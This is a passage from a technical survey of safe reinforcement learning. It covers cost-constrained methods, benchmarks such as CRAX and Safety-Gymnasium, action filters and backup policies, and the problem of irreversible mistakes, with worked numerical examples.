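λ = max(0, K_P × excess + K_I × accumulated excess + K_D × recent rise).

The middle term alone is the ordinary Lagrangian method. The first term responds immediately to the current excess. With K_P = 0.05, the robot's excess of 15 would add 0.75 to the Lagrange multiplier, making it 1.40 instead of 0.65. The last term raises the multiplier while cost is increasing. This shortens the delay, but the program still has to measure harm before it can respond.

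### Limiting each update, and carrying the budget in the state

Trust-region methods try to check an update before making it. Constrained policy optimization (CPO), which Achiam and colleagues published in 2017, uses data from the current policy to predict the cost of a slightly different one. It then looks for the change that most improves reward while keeping the predicted cost within the budget d. The new policy's action probabilities must also stay close to the old ones, because the prediction is reliable only for similar policies. If the current policy already exceeds the budget, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

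The theory allows the new policy to exceed the budget, though only by a bounded amount. As Gao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration*, set out, the bound depends on the permitted distance φ between policies:

J_c(π_new) ≤ d + √(2φ) γε / (1 − γ)².

The quantity ε is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, when the new policy rather than the old one chooses the next action. Gao and colleagues trained with φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, which makes the last term about 1,400ε. If ε is 0.1, the bound permits an excess of 140. But with a cost of at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so the guarantee doesn't rule out any possible total. In practice, CPO stays near its budget because its predictions are accurate.

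Another approach, used in the 2022 method Sauté, adds the unspent budget to the state and changes the reward to discourage overspending. A robot with 2 units left can then drive more carefully than one with 20 left in the same place. Sauté is designed to keep every episode within budget, whereas the Lagrangian method controls only the average. Simmer, a later version, also varies the starting budget during training.

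Sauté's results depend heavily on its settings. On three CRAX tasks with a budget of 25, Tomilin and colleagues measured costs of 84 to 102 when they discounted the remaining budget by 0.95 per step. At 0.999, the policy stayed within the budget but earned little reward, and its reward was negative on two of the tasks.

### What an average leaves out

Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) object, in *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, that budgets on expected cost treat rare severe harm and frequent mild harm alike. For example, a policy that causes 25 units of harm in every episode has the same expected cost as one that causes 625 units in one episode out of every 25 and none in the others. If the harm is damage to a robot, the first policy only scrapes its paint, while the second may destroy it.

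Giving disasters a very large cost only partly helps. Suppose a crash costs 500,000 and happens once in 10,000 episodes. The expected cost is 50 per episode, twice the budget of 25. But a sample of 1,000 episodes has about a 90% chance of containing no crash, in which case the measured cost is zero and the Lagrangian update lowers the penalty on harm. Researchers have also studied limits on the cost of each step, on the probability of exceeding the budget, and on conditional value at risk. These limits are stricter, but the agent still needs data or prior knowledge about the rare event.

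The other gap is that the constrained problem restricts only the final policy, so solving it doesn't ensure safe exploration during training. In the CRAX experiments, λ starts at 0, so the first updates optimize only reward, and the agent can't yet predict the cost of hazards it hasn't encountered.

### Underestimated cost and a memory of danger

Gao and colleagues trace many of the violations during training to underestimates by the cost critic, the network that predicts how much cost will follow from an action. When the policy is over budget, training moves it towards actions with low predicted cost, which favours actions whose cost the critic has underestimated.

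For example, suppose ten actions each have a true expected cost of 28, and the critic's estimate for each is equally likely to be 5 too high or 5 too low. At least one estimate will almost certainly be too low, so the lowest estimate averages about 23. That action looks safe under a budget of 25, although all ten actions exceed it. The critic also learns from its own predictions for later states, so the error spreads backwards to the actions that lead to those states.

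Gao and colleagues checked for this error by comparing the critic's predictions with the average cost of 1,000 episodes under the same policy. They tested both CPO and the PID version of the Lagrangian method, and found that the critic consistently underestimated the cost in several environments.

Their remedy, MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), adds an extra cost near places where the agent has already done harm. The program stores the harmful states that the previous policy visited, each compressed into a shorter vector. For a new state s it finds the ten nearest stored states and computes

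extra cost = √(sum of ξ / (distance² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001.

The extra cost is about 0.1 if all ten are at a distance of 1, 0.95 if they are at a distance of 0.1, and 3.2 if they coincide with s. The program rescales these values before using them. The extra cost uses the same kind of visit count as a novelty bonus, but as a penalty to discourage the agent from returning.

A weight β controls how much the extra cost matters. It rises when the critic has been underestimating costs, falls when the critic has been overestimating them, and also shrinks as training goes on. Gao and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the true costs, but the proof assumes a finite problem with a separate table entry for every state and action, which a neural network doesn't have.

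They tested MICE on eight simulated tasks, each with six random seeds, 10 million training steps and a budget of 25. In four tasks, a small robot or car had to reach goals among hazards or drive in a circle without leaving the permitted area. In the other four, robots had to run without breaking a speed limit. According to their training curves, MICE exceeded the budget much less than the PID method and CUP, another constrained method, and earned a similar or better return. On the speed-limit tasks, it stayed within budget throughout training, matched Sauté and Simmer on safety, and earned more reward than either.

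Part of this improvement could come from general caution, since adding cost anywhere has much the same effect as shrinking the budget. Gao and colleagues tested this by replacing the memory with a constant of 3, 5 or 15. The constants lowered the return, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3, so where the extra cost is added seems to matter. They also tried training two critics and using the higher estimate, which reduced the error but didn't remove it.

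MICE can't warn the agent about a danger the agent has never encountered, because the memory starts empty. For applications such as driving, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory with recorded data before the agent acts.

### Zero violation, given a safe policy

Some theoretical methods guarantee that every policy stays within budget from the first episode. Earlier work did this for a single reward, and *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) extends it to agents with several aims, such as speed and low energy use, whose relative importance depends on the user. Safety is a fixed constraint rather than one of these weighted aims, because a user who gave it little weight could otherwise end up with an unsafe policy.

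The guarantee needs a policy that is already safe with room to spare, and it needs that policy's expected cost. Li and colleagues suggest that a cautious rule-based driving program could fill this role. Before each episode, their algorithm works out a promising new policy from optimistic estimates of reward. It then computes a pessimistic upper bound on the new policy's cost. If the bound is over budget, the algorithm runs the safe policy with probability

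ψ = (upper bound − budget) / (upper bound − cost of the safe policy),

and the new one otherwise. With a budget of 25, a safe policy that costs 10 and an upper bound of 40, ψ is 15/30, or one half. The expected cost is then at most 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 25. As data brings the bound down to 28, ψ falls to one sixth and the agent learns mostly from the new policy.

Li and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy used in learning violates the constraint. This holds only if the random choice counts as part of the policy, because the new policy alone may cost 40. The guarantee also allows a single episode to cost far more than the budget. In the first episode, which has 1,000 steps that each cost up to 1, the agent assumes the worst case of 1,000, so it runs the safe policy with probability 98.5%. Otherwise it acts at random for the whole episode, which could cost the full 1,000.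 This counts as zero violation because the expected cost is still within 25.

Learning also slows down sharply when the safe policy has little room to spare. The theorem's bound on how far the final policy falls short of the best safe one contains a term proportional to

1 / (budget − cost of the safe policy)²,

and this term shrinks with the square root of the number of episodes. If the safe policy cost 22 instead of 10, the term would be 25 times as large, and the agent would need 625 times as many episodes to bring it back down.

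If the safe policy's cost is unknown, the agent can run that policy repeatedly, without violations, until its estimate is good enough. For a single constraint, 1,000-step episodes, a measured margin of 15, a planned million episodes and a 1% chance of error, the stopping rule requires about 400,000 episodes. If the agent has no safe policy at all, it must find one in a separate estimation phase, during which Li and colleagues allow violations. They show that the total violation is constant, meaning that it doesn't grow however long the agent keeps learning afterwards. The total can still be large, and all of it can occur at the beginning, when a real robot is least prepared.

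### Counting the harm done in training

The simplest measure of harm during training is the cost rate, which is the total cost divided by the total number of steps. But because this is an average, low-cost periods can offset high-cost ones. A policy that costs 40 per episode for the first fifth of training and 20 afterwards averages 24, which is within a budget of 25.

Cumulative violation counts only the excess. Tomilin and colleagues define it as the average over training of

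max(cost − d, 0) / d.

In the example, the average overshoot is 0.2 × 15/25 = 0.12, or 12% of the budget. A value of zero means the measured cost never exceeded the budget. Each measurement is an average over episodes, so a rare disaster can still go unnoticed.

Eckel and colleagues propose the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC), which measures how long the agent stays in danger once it gets there. For each episode, they divide the longest unbroken run of costly steps by the length of the episode. They then take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average these values over batches. In their experiments, they kept only the worst tenth of batches and calculated a separate figure for each third of training.

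They tried this on Circle2D, a flat world in which the agent earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. An agent that follows the boundary and one that walks straight in can have similar total costs. At the hardest level, CPO had a cost rate of 0.11, as did WCSAC, a method that limits the conditional value at risk of cost. In the last third of training, CPO's EMCC was 0.20 and WCSAC's was 0.50, or runs of about 10 and 25 steps in 50-step episodes. Eckel and colleagues conclude that CPO explored more safely.

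The comparison reverses for the final policies, with CPO ending at a cost of 8.3 against a limit of 5 and WCSAC at almost zero. A Lagrangian method had the lowest EMCC in that period, 0.19, but it had stopped exploring and settled on a path through the forbidden circle, at a cost of 9. A low EMCC can therefore result from short, careful mistakes or from consistent moderate harm, and Eckel and colleagues advise reading it together with the cost curve. They ran only three seeds per method, so small differences mean little.

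EMCC is more informative when episodes can end early. In a hopping task, one Lagrangian method had a lower cost per episode than another method early in training, largely because its robot soon fell over, ending the episode. Its longest unsafe runs were longer relative to episode length, at 0.85 compared with 0.76 for the other method.

### From Safety Gym to CRAX

OpenAI released Safety Gym, the field's first standard set of tasks, in 2019 and proposed the cost rate as a measure of safety during training. Safety-Gymnasium replaced it in 2023, with more robots, tasks and algorithms. Gao and colleagues took the navigation tasks in their experiments from Safety-Gymnasium, which Tomilin and colleagues call the most widely used benchmark for continuous control. It runs mainly on CPUs, which limits how many experiments a laboratory can run.

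CRAX, released in June 2026, runs the simulation and the learning on a graphics processor. Its top speed was 25 to 180 times that of Safety-Gymnasium on three shared tasks. The full evaluation took two weeks on one processor, and Tomilin and colleagues estimate that it would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

The eight tasks cover several kinds of harm. In three of them, a rolling robot reaches goals, pushes a block or moves in a circle without entering hazards or leaving the arena. A robot arm reaches for a target without crossing marked areas. A humanoid runs under a speed limit in one task and stays below a height limit in another. A six-legged robot walks while keeping certain feet off the ground, and a two-legged walker steps between hazards. Each task has three difficulty levels, making 24 tests.

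Tomilin and colleagues trained seven constrained methods, and one that ignores cost, for 500 million steps per run with ten seeds. Most of the methods build on PPO, a standard algorithm that limits how much each update changes the policy. A final policy counted as safe if its average cost was below 25:

| Method | How it treats cost | Tests with the highest safe reward | Tests ending safe |
|---|---|---|---|
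| PPO | ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | subtracts it from reward at a fixed price | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Lagrangian price | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Lagrangian price with PID control | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | puts the remaining budget in the state | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | raises a penalty while over budget | 8 | 71% |
| FOCOPS | trust region | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | improves reward when within budget, otherwise cuts cost | 3 | 58% |

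No method was best everywhere. PPOLag was the safest, but at the hardest level of the goal task it earned a reward of 7, while P3O earned 56 and was also safe. FOCOPS was excellent at pushing the block but barely learned to walk between hazards, where its reward at the easiest level was about a tenth of P3O's. The safety percentages make some differences look larger than they are, because a cost of 25.1 counts as a failure just as a cost of 250 does. None of P3O's seven failures had a cost above 29, whereas PPOSauté's cost on the block task was at least 244 at every level.

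The rankings also depend on settings unrelated to safety. When Tomilin and colleagues reduced the size of PPO's permitted updates, the rewards of PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O on the easiest block task rose from between 25 and 34 to about 81, which put all three ahead of FOCOPS, while their costs hardly changed. When learning from camera images, no method learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks, and on the other three the constrained methods earned less and kept to the budget less reliably.

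Tomilin and colleagues also measured cumulative violation for four of the methods at the easiest level. On two tasks none of them exceeded the budget, but even PPO ended within it, so these tasks hardly tested a method's ability to stay within the budget. On the block and circle tasks all four methods exceeded it noticeably, because the agent had to find out which actions were harmful before it could avoid them. P3O learned fastest on average and also had the most violations on nearly every task. PPOPID had fewer violations than PPOLag on every task where either had any, as it was designed to.

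The gap between a safe final policy and safe training was largest for the humanoid with a speed limit. PPOLag, PPOPID and P3O all exceeded the cost budget during training but finished within it, with costs of 12, 14 and 19. P3O's average excess was larger than the budget itself. If every episode ran its full 2,000 steps, the excess totalled over 6 million units of cost across 250,000 episodes. Of the four algorithms, only FOCOPS stayed within budget throughout, and it hardly learned to run, with a final reward of 228 compared with 2,443 for PPOLag.

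## Backup policies, action filters and returning to safety

An action filter checks each action before it is taken, whereas a method that corrects its policy after measuring harm always lets some harm happen first. The learner proposes an action, and the filter predicts what would follow. If it predicts a bad outcome, it either alters the action or hands control to a backup policy, a cautious policy known or assumed to be safe. The learner can be any ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

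In the cliff example, the check needs only a map to forbid the fatal action in each of the 11 dangerous squares. A Q-learning agent with ε = 0.1 then never falls, and its return on the edge path is about −15 per episode instead of −48, because a random move now adds only a step or two. Robots rarely have such a map, so the designs differ in how they predict danger, as well as in what they do when they reject an action. Logical shields remove unsafe actions from the learner's options, and safety layers replace an unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Recovery policies take control until the danger has passed, while learned resets undo what the agent has done and return it to its starting point.

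### Logical shields

A shield needs a model of the safety-relevant parts of the environment and a rule in temporal logic, such as "never enter a state in which two robots collide". If the model is correct and involves no randomness, an agent with a shield never breaks the rule. For uncertain environments, *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues, 2022) computes each action's risk of breaking the rule within the next k steps, assuming the safest possible behaviour afterwards. The shield blocks an action if its risk is too far above that of the safest action available.

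Because the threshold is relative, at least one action always remains. A shield might permit any action up to twice as risky as the safest one. It would then block an action with a 5% risk when the safest carries 1%, but allow one with a 60% risk when the safest carries 30%, so it protects the agent least in the most dangerous places. The horizon k is another weakness, because a five-step shield can let a car that needs eight steps to stop reach a position where every action ends in a crash.

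Computing the risks for every state in advance takes time and memory that grow exponentially with the size of the problem. Könighofer and colleagues instead compute them while the agent is on its way to its next decision. For instance, a service robot in a corridor has until it reaches the next junction to finish the computation. The computation is not guaranteed to finish by then, so the robot must be able to wait.

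*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a test on a slippery grid with lava. With risk thresholds of 1% and 0.1%, the shielded agents stayed away from the lava, earned high rewards early and committed few violations. The unshielded agent ended with a reasonable reward but slipped into the lava throughout training.

A shield can also be too strict for the agent to finish its task. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) proposes loosening the shield's threshold when progress stalls and restoring it once progress resumes. This lets the agent continue, but a lack of progress isn't evidence that the blocked actions are safe.

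### Moving to the nearest safe action

A robot with continuous actions has no list from which to delete the bad ones. In 2018 Dalal and colleagues added a safety layer that projects the proposed action onto the set of safe ones. It uses a linear model, learned beforehand, of how each action changes the quantities that must stay within limits, and solves

minimise ‖a′ − a‖² subject to c(s) + g(s)·a′ ≤ C,

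where a is the proposal, a′ the corrected action, c(s) the present value of the limited quantity, g(s) its sensitivity to the action and C the limit.

Suppose a robot is 0.5 m from a wall, must stay at least 0.2 m away, and chooses a new velocity every 0.1 seconds. It proposes to move at 5 m/s towards the wall and 2 m/s along it. The fastest permitted approach is 3 m/s, so the layer changes (5, 2) to (3, 2) and leaves the sideways motion alone. But after that step the robot is exactly at the limit and must immediately stop moving towards the wall, which would take a heavy robot several steps. Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025), in *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, point out that the method assumes a single step is enough to avoid any violation.

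Newer filters combine correction with a backup. The filter in *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) uses a network trained to estimate safety over a longer horizon. The filter searches for the certified action closest to the proposed one. If it finds none within a fixed number of steps, a learned fallback policy acts instead.

Corrections can also keep a robot near danger. ATACOM, a safety layer for robots with known dynamics, scales down the part of a movement at right angles to a limit and leaves the part along the limit free. The scaling works in both directions. If it reduces movement to a tenth close to a wall, a robot that proposes to back away at 50 cm/s retreats at only 5 cm/s. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, remove this side effect. Their version, ATACOM-DC, first cancels any drift, such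 as the pull of gravity towards a limit, and then computes how fast the remaining action u would change each constraint:

ċ = J(s) G(s) u.

G(s) describes how actions move the robot, and J(s) describes how movement changes the constraint value. If ċ is positive, the robot would move towards the limit, so the layer scales the action down. If ċ is negative, the layer ignores that constraint.

Magliano and colleagues tested this in simulation with 15 random seeds per experiment. A seven-jointed KUKA arm and a three-jointed arm learned to hit an air-hockey puck into a goal, and a quadrotor drone learned to follow a moving target around a pillar. On every task, the directional version learned faster than the original ATACOM and generally ended with better results. With it, the KUKA arm hit the puck harder and scored more often. An unconstrained learner couldn't learn the KUKA task, and its final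 policy on the drone task still broke the limits.

Both versions of ATACOM had close to zero violations. The directional version usually had the same number or fewer over all of training, though not fewer in the first epochs, when its looser limits allow more movement. In air hockey, the faster strokes caused small violations because the layer's model leaves out motor torques and the low-level controller. The directional version keeps the original's guarantee, but this assumes a perfect model, and the model's errors matter more when the robot moves faster. When the robot learned the constraints from data, the directional version helped in one version of the planar task and had no clear effect in another.

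### Recovery policies and learned resets

Escaping some situations takes a sequence of actions, which a second policy can learn. In *Leave No Trace* (2018), Eysenbach and colleagues trained one policy to do a task and another to return the agent to its starting state. The reset policy's value function estimates whether the agent could return after a proposed action. If the estimate is too low, the reset policy takes over early, which reduces the need for manual resets. In *Recovery RL* (2021), Thananjeyan and colleagues trained the second policy to steer away from violations, but not to return the agent to its starting state. Before the task policy began to act, they used recorded data to learn where violations were likely.

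Both methods check safety by estimating what the second policy can do, so what counts as safe depends on the robot's skill, as it did for the rover with a worn wheel.

Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues train the safety policy completely before exploration begins. They reason that a hiker can walk safely on unfamiliar ground because keeping one's balance works in much the same way everywhere. In the first phase, the safety policy practises in a simulator that can start it in any state. It earns 1 for every step spent in a stable region, such as upright and nearly motionless, and 0 elsewhere. If it takes T steps to reach that region and then stays, its discounted return is

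x = γᵀ / (1 − γ), so T = ln((1 − γ)x) / ln γ.

At γ = 0.99, a return of 74 means about 30 steps to safety and a return of 49.5 means about 70. In the second phase, a goal-conditioned policy learns to reach positions while the program monitors this estimate, averaged over the worst tenth of predicted outcomes. In a cart-pole balancing task, the safety policy took over if the estimated time to safety rose above 70 steps and gave control back once it fell below 30.

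The predicted time to return to safety is a poor warning on its own, because the true time jumps to infinity once recovery is impossible, and a neural network smooths over that jump. The program therefore also predicts how close the system will come to its physical limits, and assigns the maximum risk if it will come too close.

The cart made at most 27 mistakes in each of 12 runs of 500,000 steps, and a simulated drone made at most 7 in each of nine runs of a million steps. Some runs on each task had no mistakes. A standard learner without protection made far more mistakes, but it reached about 98% of its goals on the cart task, compared with 70% for the protected learner. This was partly because the safety policy kept the cart away from goals near the ends of the track. On the drone task, the two learners had similar success rates.

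Lowering both cart thresholds to 30 steps eliminated mistakes but made the success rate very low, while raising both to 70 had the opposite effect. The drone was safest with equal thresholds and behaved less stably when they differed. Someone with a new robot would have to find suitable settings through experiments, some of which would go wrong.

*Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023) describes SaGui, in which a safety policy, called the guide, also teaches a student policy. The guide is trained first, in a controlled setting, where it learns to avoid costs while moving around as much as possible. The student then learns the real task. In each episode, the student acts until it incurs its first cost, and the guide acts for the rest of the episode. The student also earns extra reward for actions the guide would be likely to choose, and this reward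 counts for more when the student is unsafe. On three Safety Gym navigation tasks, SaGui stayed within its cost budget throughout the student's training. But because the guide takes over only after some harm has occurred, the method suits a budget of small collisions and would be useless if the first collision destroyed the robot.

### SOOPER

SOOPER combines a backup policy with a cost budget and an estimate of model uncertainty (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026, *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*). The backup, called the prior policy, is a conservative policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. A second policy, the explorer, is meant to perform better.

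At every step, the program adds the cost already incurred in the episode to a pessimistic prediction of the cost to come. The explorer's action a goes ahead only if

cost so far + γᵗ Q(s, a) < d,

where d is the budget and t is the number of steps taken. Q(s, a) is the predicted cost of taking action a now and following the backup policy from then on. Each predicted step adds

c + λσ,

where c is its expected cost, σ is the model's uncertainty about what will happen, and λ sets how much uncertainty counts. As in ActSafe's camera experiments, σ comes from the disagreement among several neural networks.

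Suppose the budget is 25, the agent has spent 18, and the discounted prediction is 5. The total is 23, so the explorer acts. Later, the agent has spent 21 and the explorer proposes an action with a prediction of 6. The total of 27 exceeds the budget, so the backup acts instead. Suppose 3 of those 6 units are expected harm and the other 3 are the uncertainty penalty. If data from later episodes reduce the penalty to 0.9, the total for the same proposal in the same position falls to 24.9, and the explorer acts. As the model improves, more of the explorer's proposals can therefore go ahead under the same budget.

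The explorer learns mostly in simulated episodes generated by the model. These have no cost limit, but an episode ends at any action that would fail the test. The explorer then receives a final reward equal to a pessimistic estimate of what the backup would earn from that point. If that estimate is 40 and the explorer can find a permitted route that earns 55, training favors that route. If its best permitted route earns 30, training favors letting the backup take over. A bonus for visiting uncertain states encourages the explorer to collect the data that will relax the test. SOOPER expands its safe set while learning the task, whereas ActSafe, described earlier, does so in a separate phase that ignores reward.

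Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected discounted cost stays within the budget in every episode. They also prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so average performance approaches that of the best safe policy. The proofs rely on much the same assumptions about noise and Lipschitz constants as ActSafe's. They also require a bound on the norm of the dynamics, and Fiedler and colleagues found that nobody knows how to obtain bounds of this kind.

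The backup must also meet the budget under every model considered plausible at the start, and its cost from every state must be no higher than that of the best safe policy. This is a demanding requirement, because the explorer will visit states that the backup would never enter on its own. As with ActSafe, the limit applies only to the expected cost, so a single episode can still exceed it.

In simulation, Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five tasks, including walking robots, navigation and a race car, with five seeds each. They trained each backup under physics that differed from the test environment, for example with a different pole length or motor strength. SOOPER kept its average cost within budget throughout training on every task, and earned at least as much reward as every competing method that also did so. The competing methods included SAILR, an earlier method that also relies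 on a backup, and two standard methods for constrained problems. SOOPER also stayed within budget when it learned from 64 × 64 pixel images, and when its backup was trained on two million recorded steps instead of in a simulator.

The hardware test used a small remote-controlled race car, steered 60 times a second, that had to reach a goal behind three tyres. The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so doubling the speed quadrupled the cost. The backup came from a simulator based on simple physics. Over five runs, the car ended with roughly twice the backup's reward and stayed within its cost limit throughout. In a second set of five runs, the backup came from 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, roughly ten minutes, and the car again improved within the limit. This is rare evidence from a physical robot, though it comes from one car on one small course.

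A backup can also help the explorer learn. Wendl and colleagues halved the radius of the goal in a navigation task and compared a backup that could already reach the larger goal with one that only braked. Both kept the robot within budget, but the explorer learned more slowly with the braking backup. In both cases the explorer started from the policy trained on the larger goal. Explorers that started from scratch failed to learn the task within 200 episodes with either backup.

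### What a filter does to learning

An agent trained with a filter may act unsafely once the filter is removed, because it never learned the values of the forbidden actions. Suppose the Q-learning agent whose shield forbids every step over the cliff started with all its action values at 0, and its updates considered only permitted actions. The permitted actions on the edge path now have values between about −1 and −13, while the forbidden ones are still at 0 because the agent has never taken them. Without the shield, a greedy agent would choose "right" at the start and fall immediately. If it kept learning with a step size of one half, it would fall 11 times, once from each dangerous square, before reaching the goal.

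Könighofer and colleagues found the same kind of dependence in a two-player version of the computer game *Snake*. Shields improved performance during learning in every case. In most experiments, however, agents trained with a shield behaved less safely when it was removed after training than agents trained without one, even if the shield had given a negative reward for each blocked action. The researchers conclude that an agent that learned with a shield probably still needs it afterwards.

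A learner can keep the skill it gained with a shield after the shield is removed, even if it hasn't learned to follow the safety rule without it. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022), a learner that lost its shield after 1,000 episodes still produced better episodes than an unshielded learner, because the shield had helped it find a rare reward early. When the shield was phased out gradually, performance stayed about as good as with the shield. But this comparison measured the quality of episodes, and only agents with a shield in place never broke the safety rule.

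Keeping the filter avoids the problem. Oh, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering*, prove that a perfect filter then costs nothing in final performance. A perfect filter steps in only when an action could take the agent out of the largest region in which it can stay safe forever. The proof treats the filter as part of the environment. On the cliff edge, if the filter turns "down" into "right", the agent in effect has two buttons for the same move. It loses no safe option, so the best policy it can learn with the filter is as good as the best safe policy. (Without the filter, the two buttons do different things. If each of the 11 dangerous squares had such a pair and the agent chose between them at random, it would get past the cliff once in 2,048 attempts.)

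The theorem applies to any learning algorithm that would converge without a filter. It assumes that a perfect filter exists, that every episode starts inside the safe region, and that the dynamics never change. It does not address how long learning takes. In Safety Gymnasium tests, Oh and colleagues recorded no violations during training and final rewards at least as high as without a filter.

If a filter is added only after training, the policy may keep proposing actions that the filter has to correct, which causes jerky switching known as chattering. *Turning Safety into Competence* therefore uses the same filter in training and deployment, so that the policy learns to avoid unnecessary corrections. SOOPER's simulated endings also teach its policy to avoid intervention. The policy triggered the backup less and less over training, while a version without the endings got no signal when it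 triggered the backup, and its costs stayed high. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), a filter that corrected a drifting car's planned path sped up training and raised the car's reward, and the corrections became smaller and less frequent as the car learned. A policy that needs fewer corrections fits its filter better, but it may still be unsafe without the filter.

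Most real filters block some safe actions, which may put the best safe policy out of reach. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), removing one term from the training of a learned filter left it valid but more restrictive than necessary, and the agent controlled its system less well. An overly strict filter can also prevent the agent from gathering the evidence that would correct it. If the filter wrongly treats a corridor as dangerous, the agent never enters it and the filter never changes. Similarly, the timid mice couldn't learn from short visits that long ones were safe. SOOPER reduces this problem by rewarding visits to uncertain states and updating its test with the results. Its explorer can learn about a forbidden region from nearby states, but only as far as the model generalises correctly.

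Data collected by a cautious policy may also be unsuitable for training another policy. When Yang and colleagues let only SaGui's guide act, training was safe but the student never learned a good safe policy. The student ended up safe when it acted alone, but it exceeded the cost limit early in training. It needed both experience of its own behaviour and the guide's help when that behaviour went wrong.

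### When the backup can't cope

With an action filter, safety depends on the backup policy, which has to work in situations where the exploring policy has just run into danger. In the best cart settings tested by Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues, every mistake happened while the safety policy was in control. The program had detected the danger but switched too late. In a typical failure, the networks' estimates of the time to safety differed widely just before the mistake, which suggests that the safety policy had seldom trained on such states. The goal-seeking policy had taken the cart to places the safety policy rarely reached on its own.

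The number of mistakes depended heavily on the quality of the safety policy. One of the four trained for the cart allowed no mistakes in three runs of exploration, while another allowed more than 25 in its worst run. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues propose switching to the safety policy earlier when the networks disagree, and continuing to train it during exploration. SOOPER already does something similar to the earlier switching, since disagreement raises its predicted cost.

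A backup can also stop matching what the robot can do. Say a car's brakes slow it by 5 m/s every second, so that it can stop from 10 m/s in 10 metres, and a filter triggers the backup, full braking, when a wall is 11 metres away. If wear reduces the braking to 4 m/s every second, the car needs 12.5 metres and hits the wall at about 3.5 m/s, even though the filter and the backup both worked as designed. If the brakes were improved instead, the car could stop in less space, but the filter would still step in at 11 metres, earlier than necessary.

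Wendl and colleagues tested a mild version of this mismatch. They trained backups without noise, then added random noise of up to 0.25 to actions that ranged from −1 to 1. SOOPER still kept its average cost within budget on all five tasks because the backups were conservative enough to tolerate the noise. In this test, however, the noise was present from the first real episode and didn't grow. SOOPER re-estimates the backup's cost as data come in, but its model pools data from every episode, so thousands of stops with good brakes would outweigh the first few with worn ones. SaGui's guide stays fixed while the student trains, and Yang and colleagues warn that it may give no useful protection if costs or typical behaviour differ from those it learned on.

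For the car, an occasional practice stop on an empty road would reveal the wear before the backup was needed. This would test the backup as the practice gap tested the jumping robot, but neither SOOPER nor the two-phase method schedules such tests.

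## Mistakes that cannot be undone, and asking for help

A practice stop on an empty road is useful because a driver who stops too late can try again. Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents also assume that the agent can recover from its mistakes. A typical guarantee is that regret grows more slowly than the number of steps T, so the average loss per step approaches zero. The agent can make any number of mistakes, as long as they become rare enough for later good behaviour to outweigh them. But a self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

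Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, list the usual ways of giving an agent a second chance after a mistake. Some theorists reset the agent at the start of each episode, and others assume that it can get from any state to any other. A less obvious way is to judge the agent only against what it could still achieve from its current state, so that earlier mistakes don't count against it.

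A problem called Heaven or Hell shows what happens without such assumptions. The agent starts with two actions. One leads to a reward of 1 at every later step, and the other to a reward of 0 at every later step. The agent learns which is which only after choosing, when it can no longer switch. For any rule it follows, there is an arrangement of the two actions in which it picks the wrong one with probability at least one half, so its expected regret in that arrangement is at least about T/2.

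### How small risks compound

If a single catastrophe ends everything, what matters is the probability of getting through every step, which is the product of the probabilities for each one. At 99.9% per step,

0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37,

so the agent has a 63% chance of a catastrophe within 1,000 steps. For a 99% chance of surviving 1,000 steps, it can afford a risk of about 1 in 100,000 per step, and for a million steps about 1 in 100 million. A budget on expected cost doesn't prevent this, because it can allow a 0.1% chance of losing the robot in every one of 1,000 episodes.

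Even if the average risk per step approaches zero, the probability of survival can approach zero too. Suppose the risk at step t is 1/t from step 2 onwards. The probability of surviving to step n is then ½ × ⅔ × ¾ × … × (n − 1)/n = 1/n. If the risk is 1/t² instead, the probability of survival never falls below one half.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, therefore use a stricter definition of regret. The agent can consult a mentor, and regret is the mentor's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. They require this total regret, rather than the average per step, to approach zero as the number of time steps T grows.

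### An agent that must try everything

An agent is asymptotically optimal if the value of its behaviour eventually approaches the best value achievable from its current position. This standard is lenient because an agent in a trap counts as optimal if no other behaviour would do better there. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that even this standard is dangerous if the agent must meet it in every environment that a computer program could simulate.

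Suppose the agent keeps getting the chance to jump off a roof but jumps only five times. A second environment could behave exactly like the real one until the sixth jump and then give the maximum reward forever. Because it never makes that jump, the agent would have the same experiences and act the same way in both environments. It would miss the maximum reward in the second one, so it isn't asymptotically optimal there. An agent guaranteed to be asymptotically optimal must therefore keep trying every course of action in every situation that keeps recurring. The proof assumes that the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal reward forever, because an agent that found one could stop exploring.

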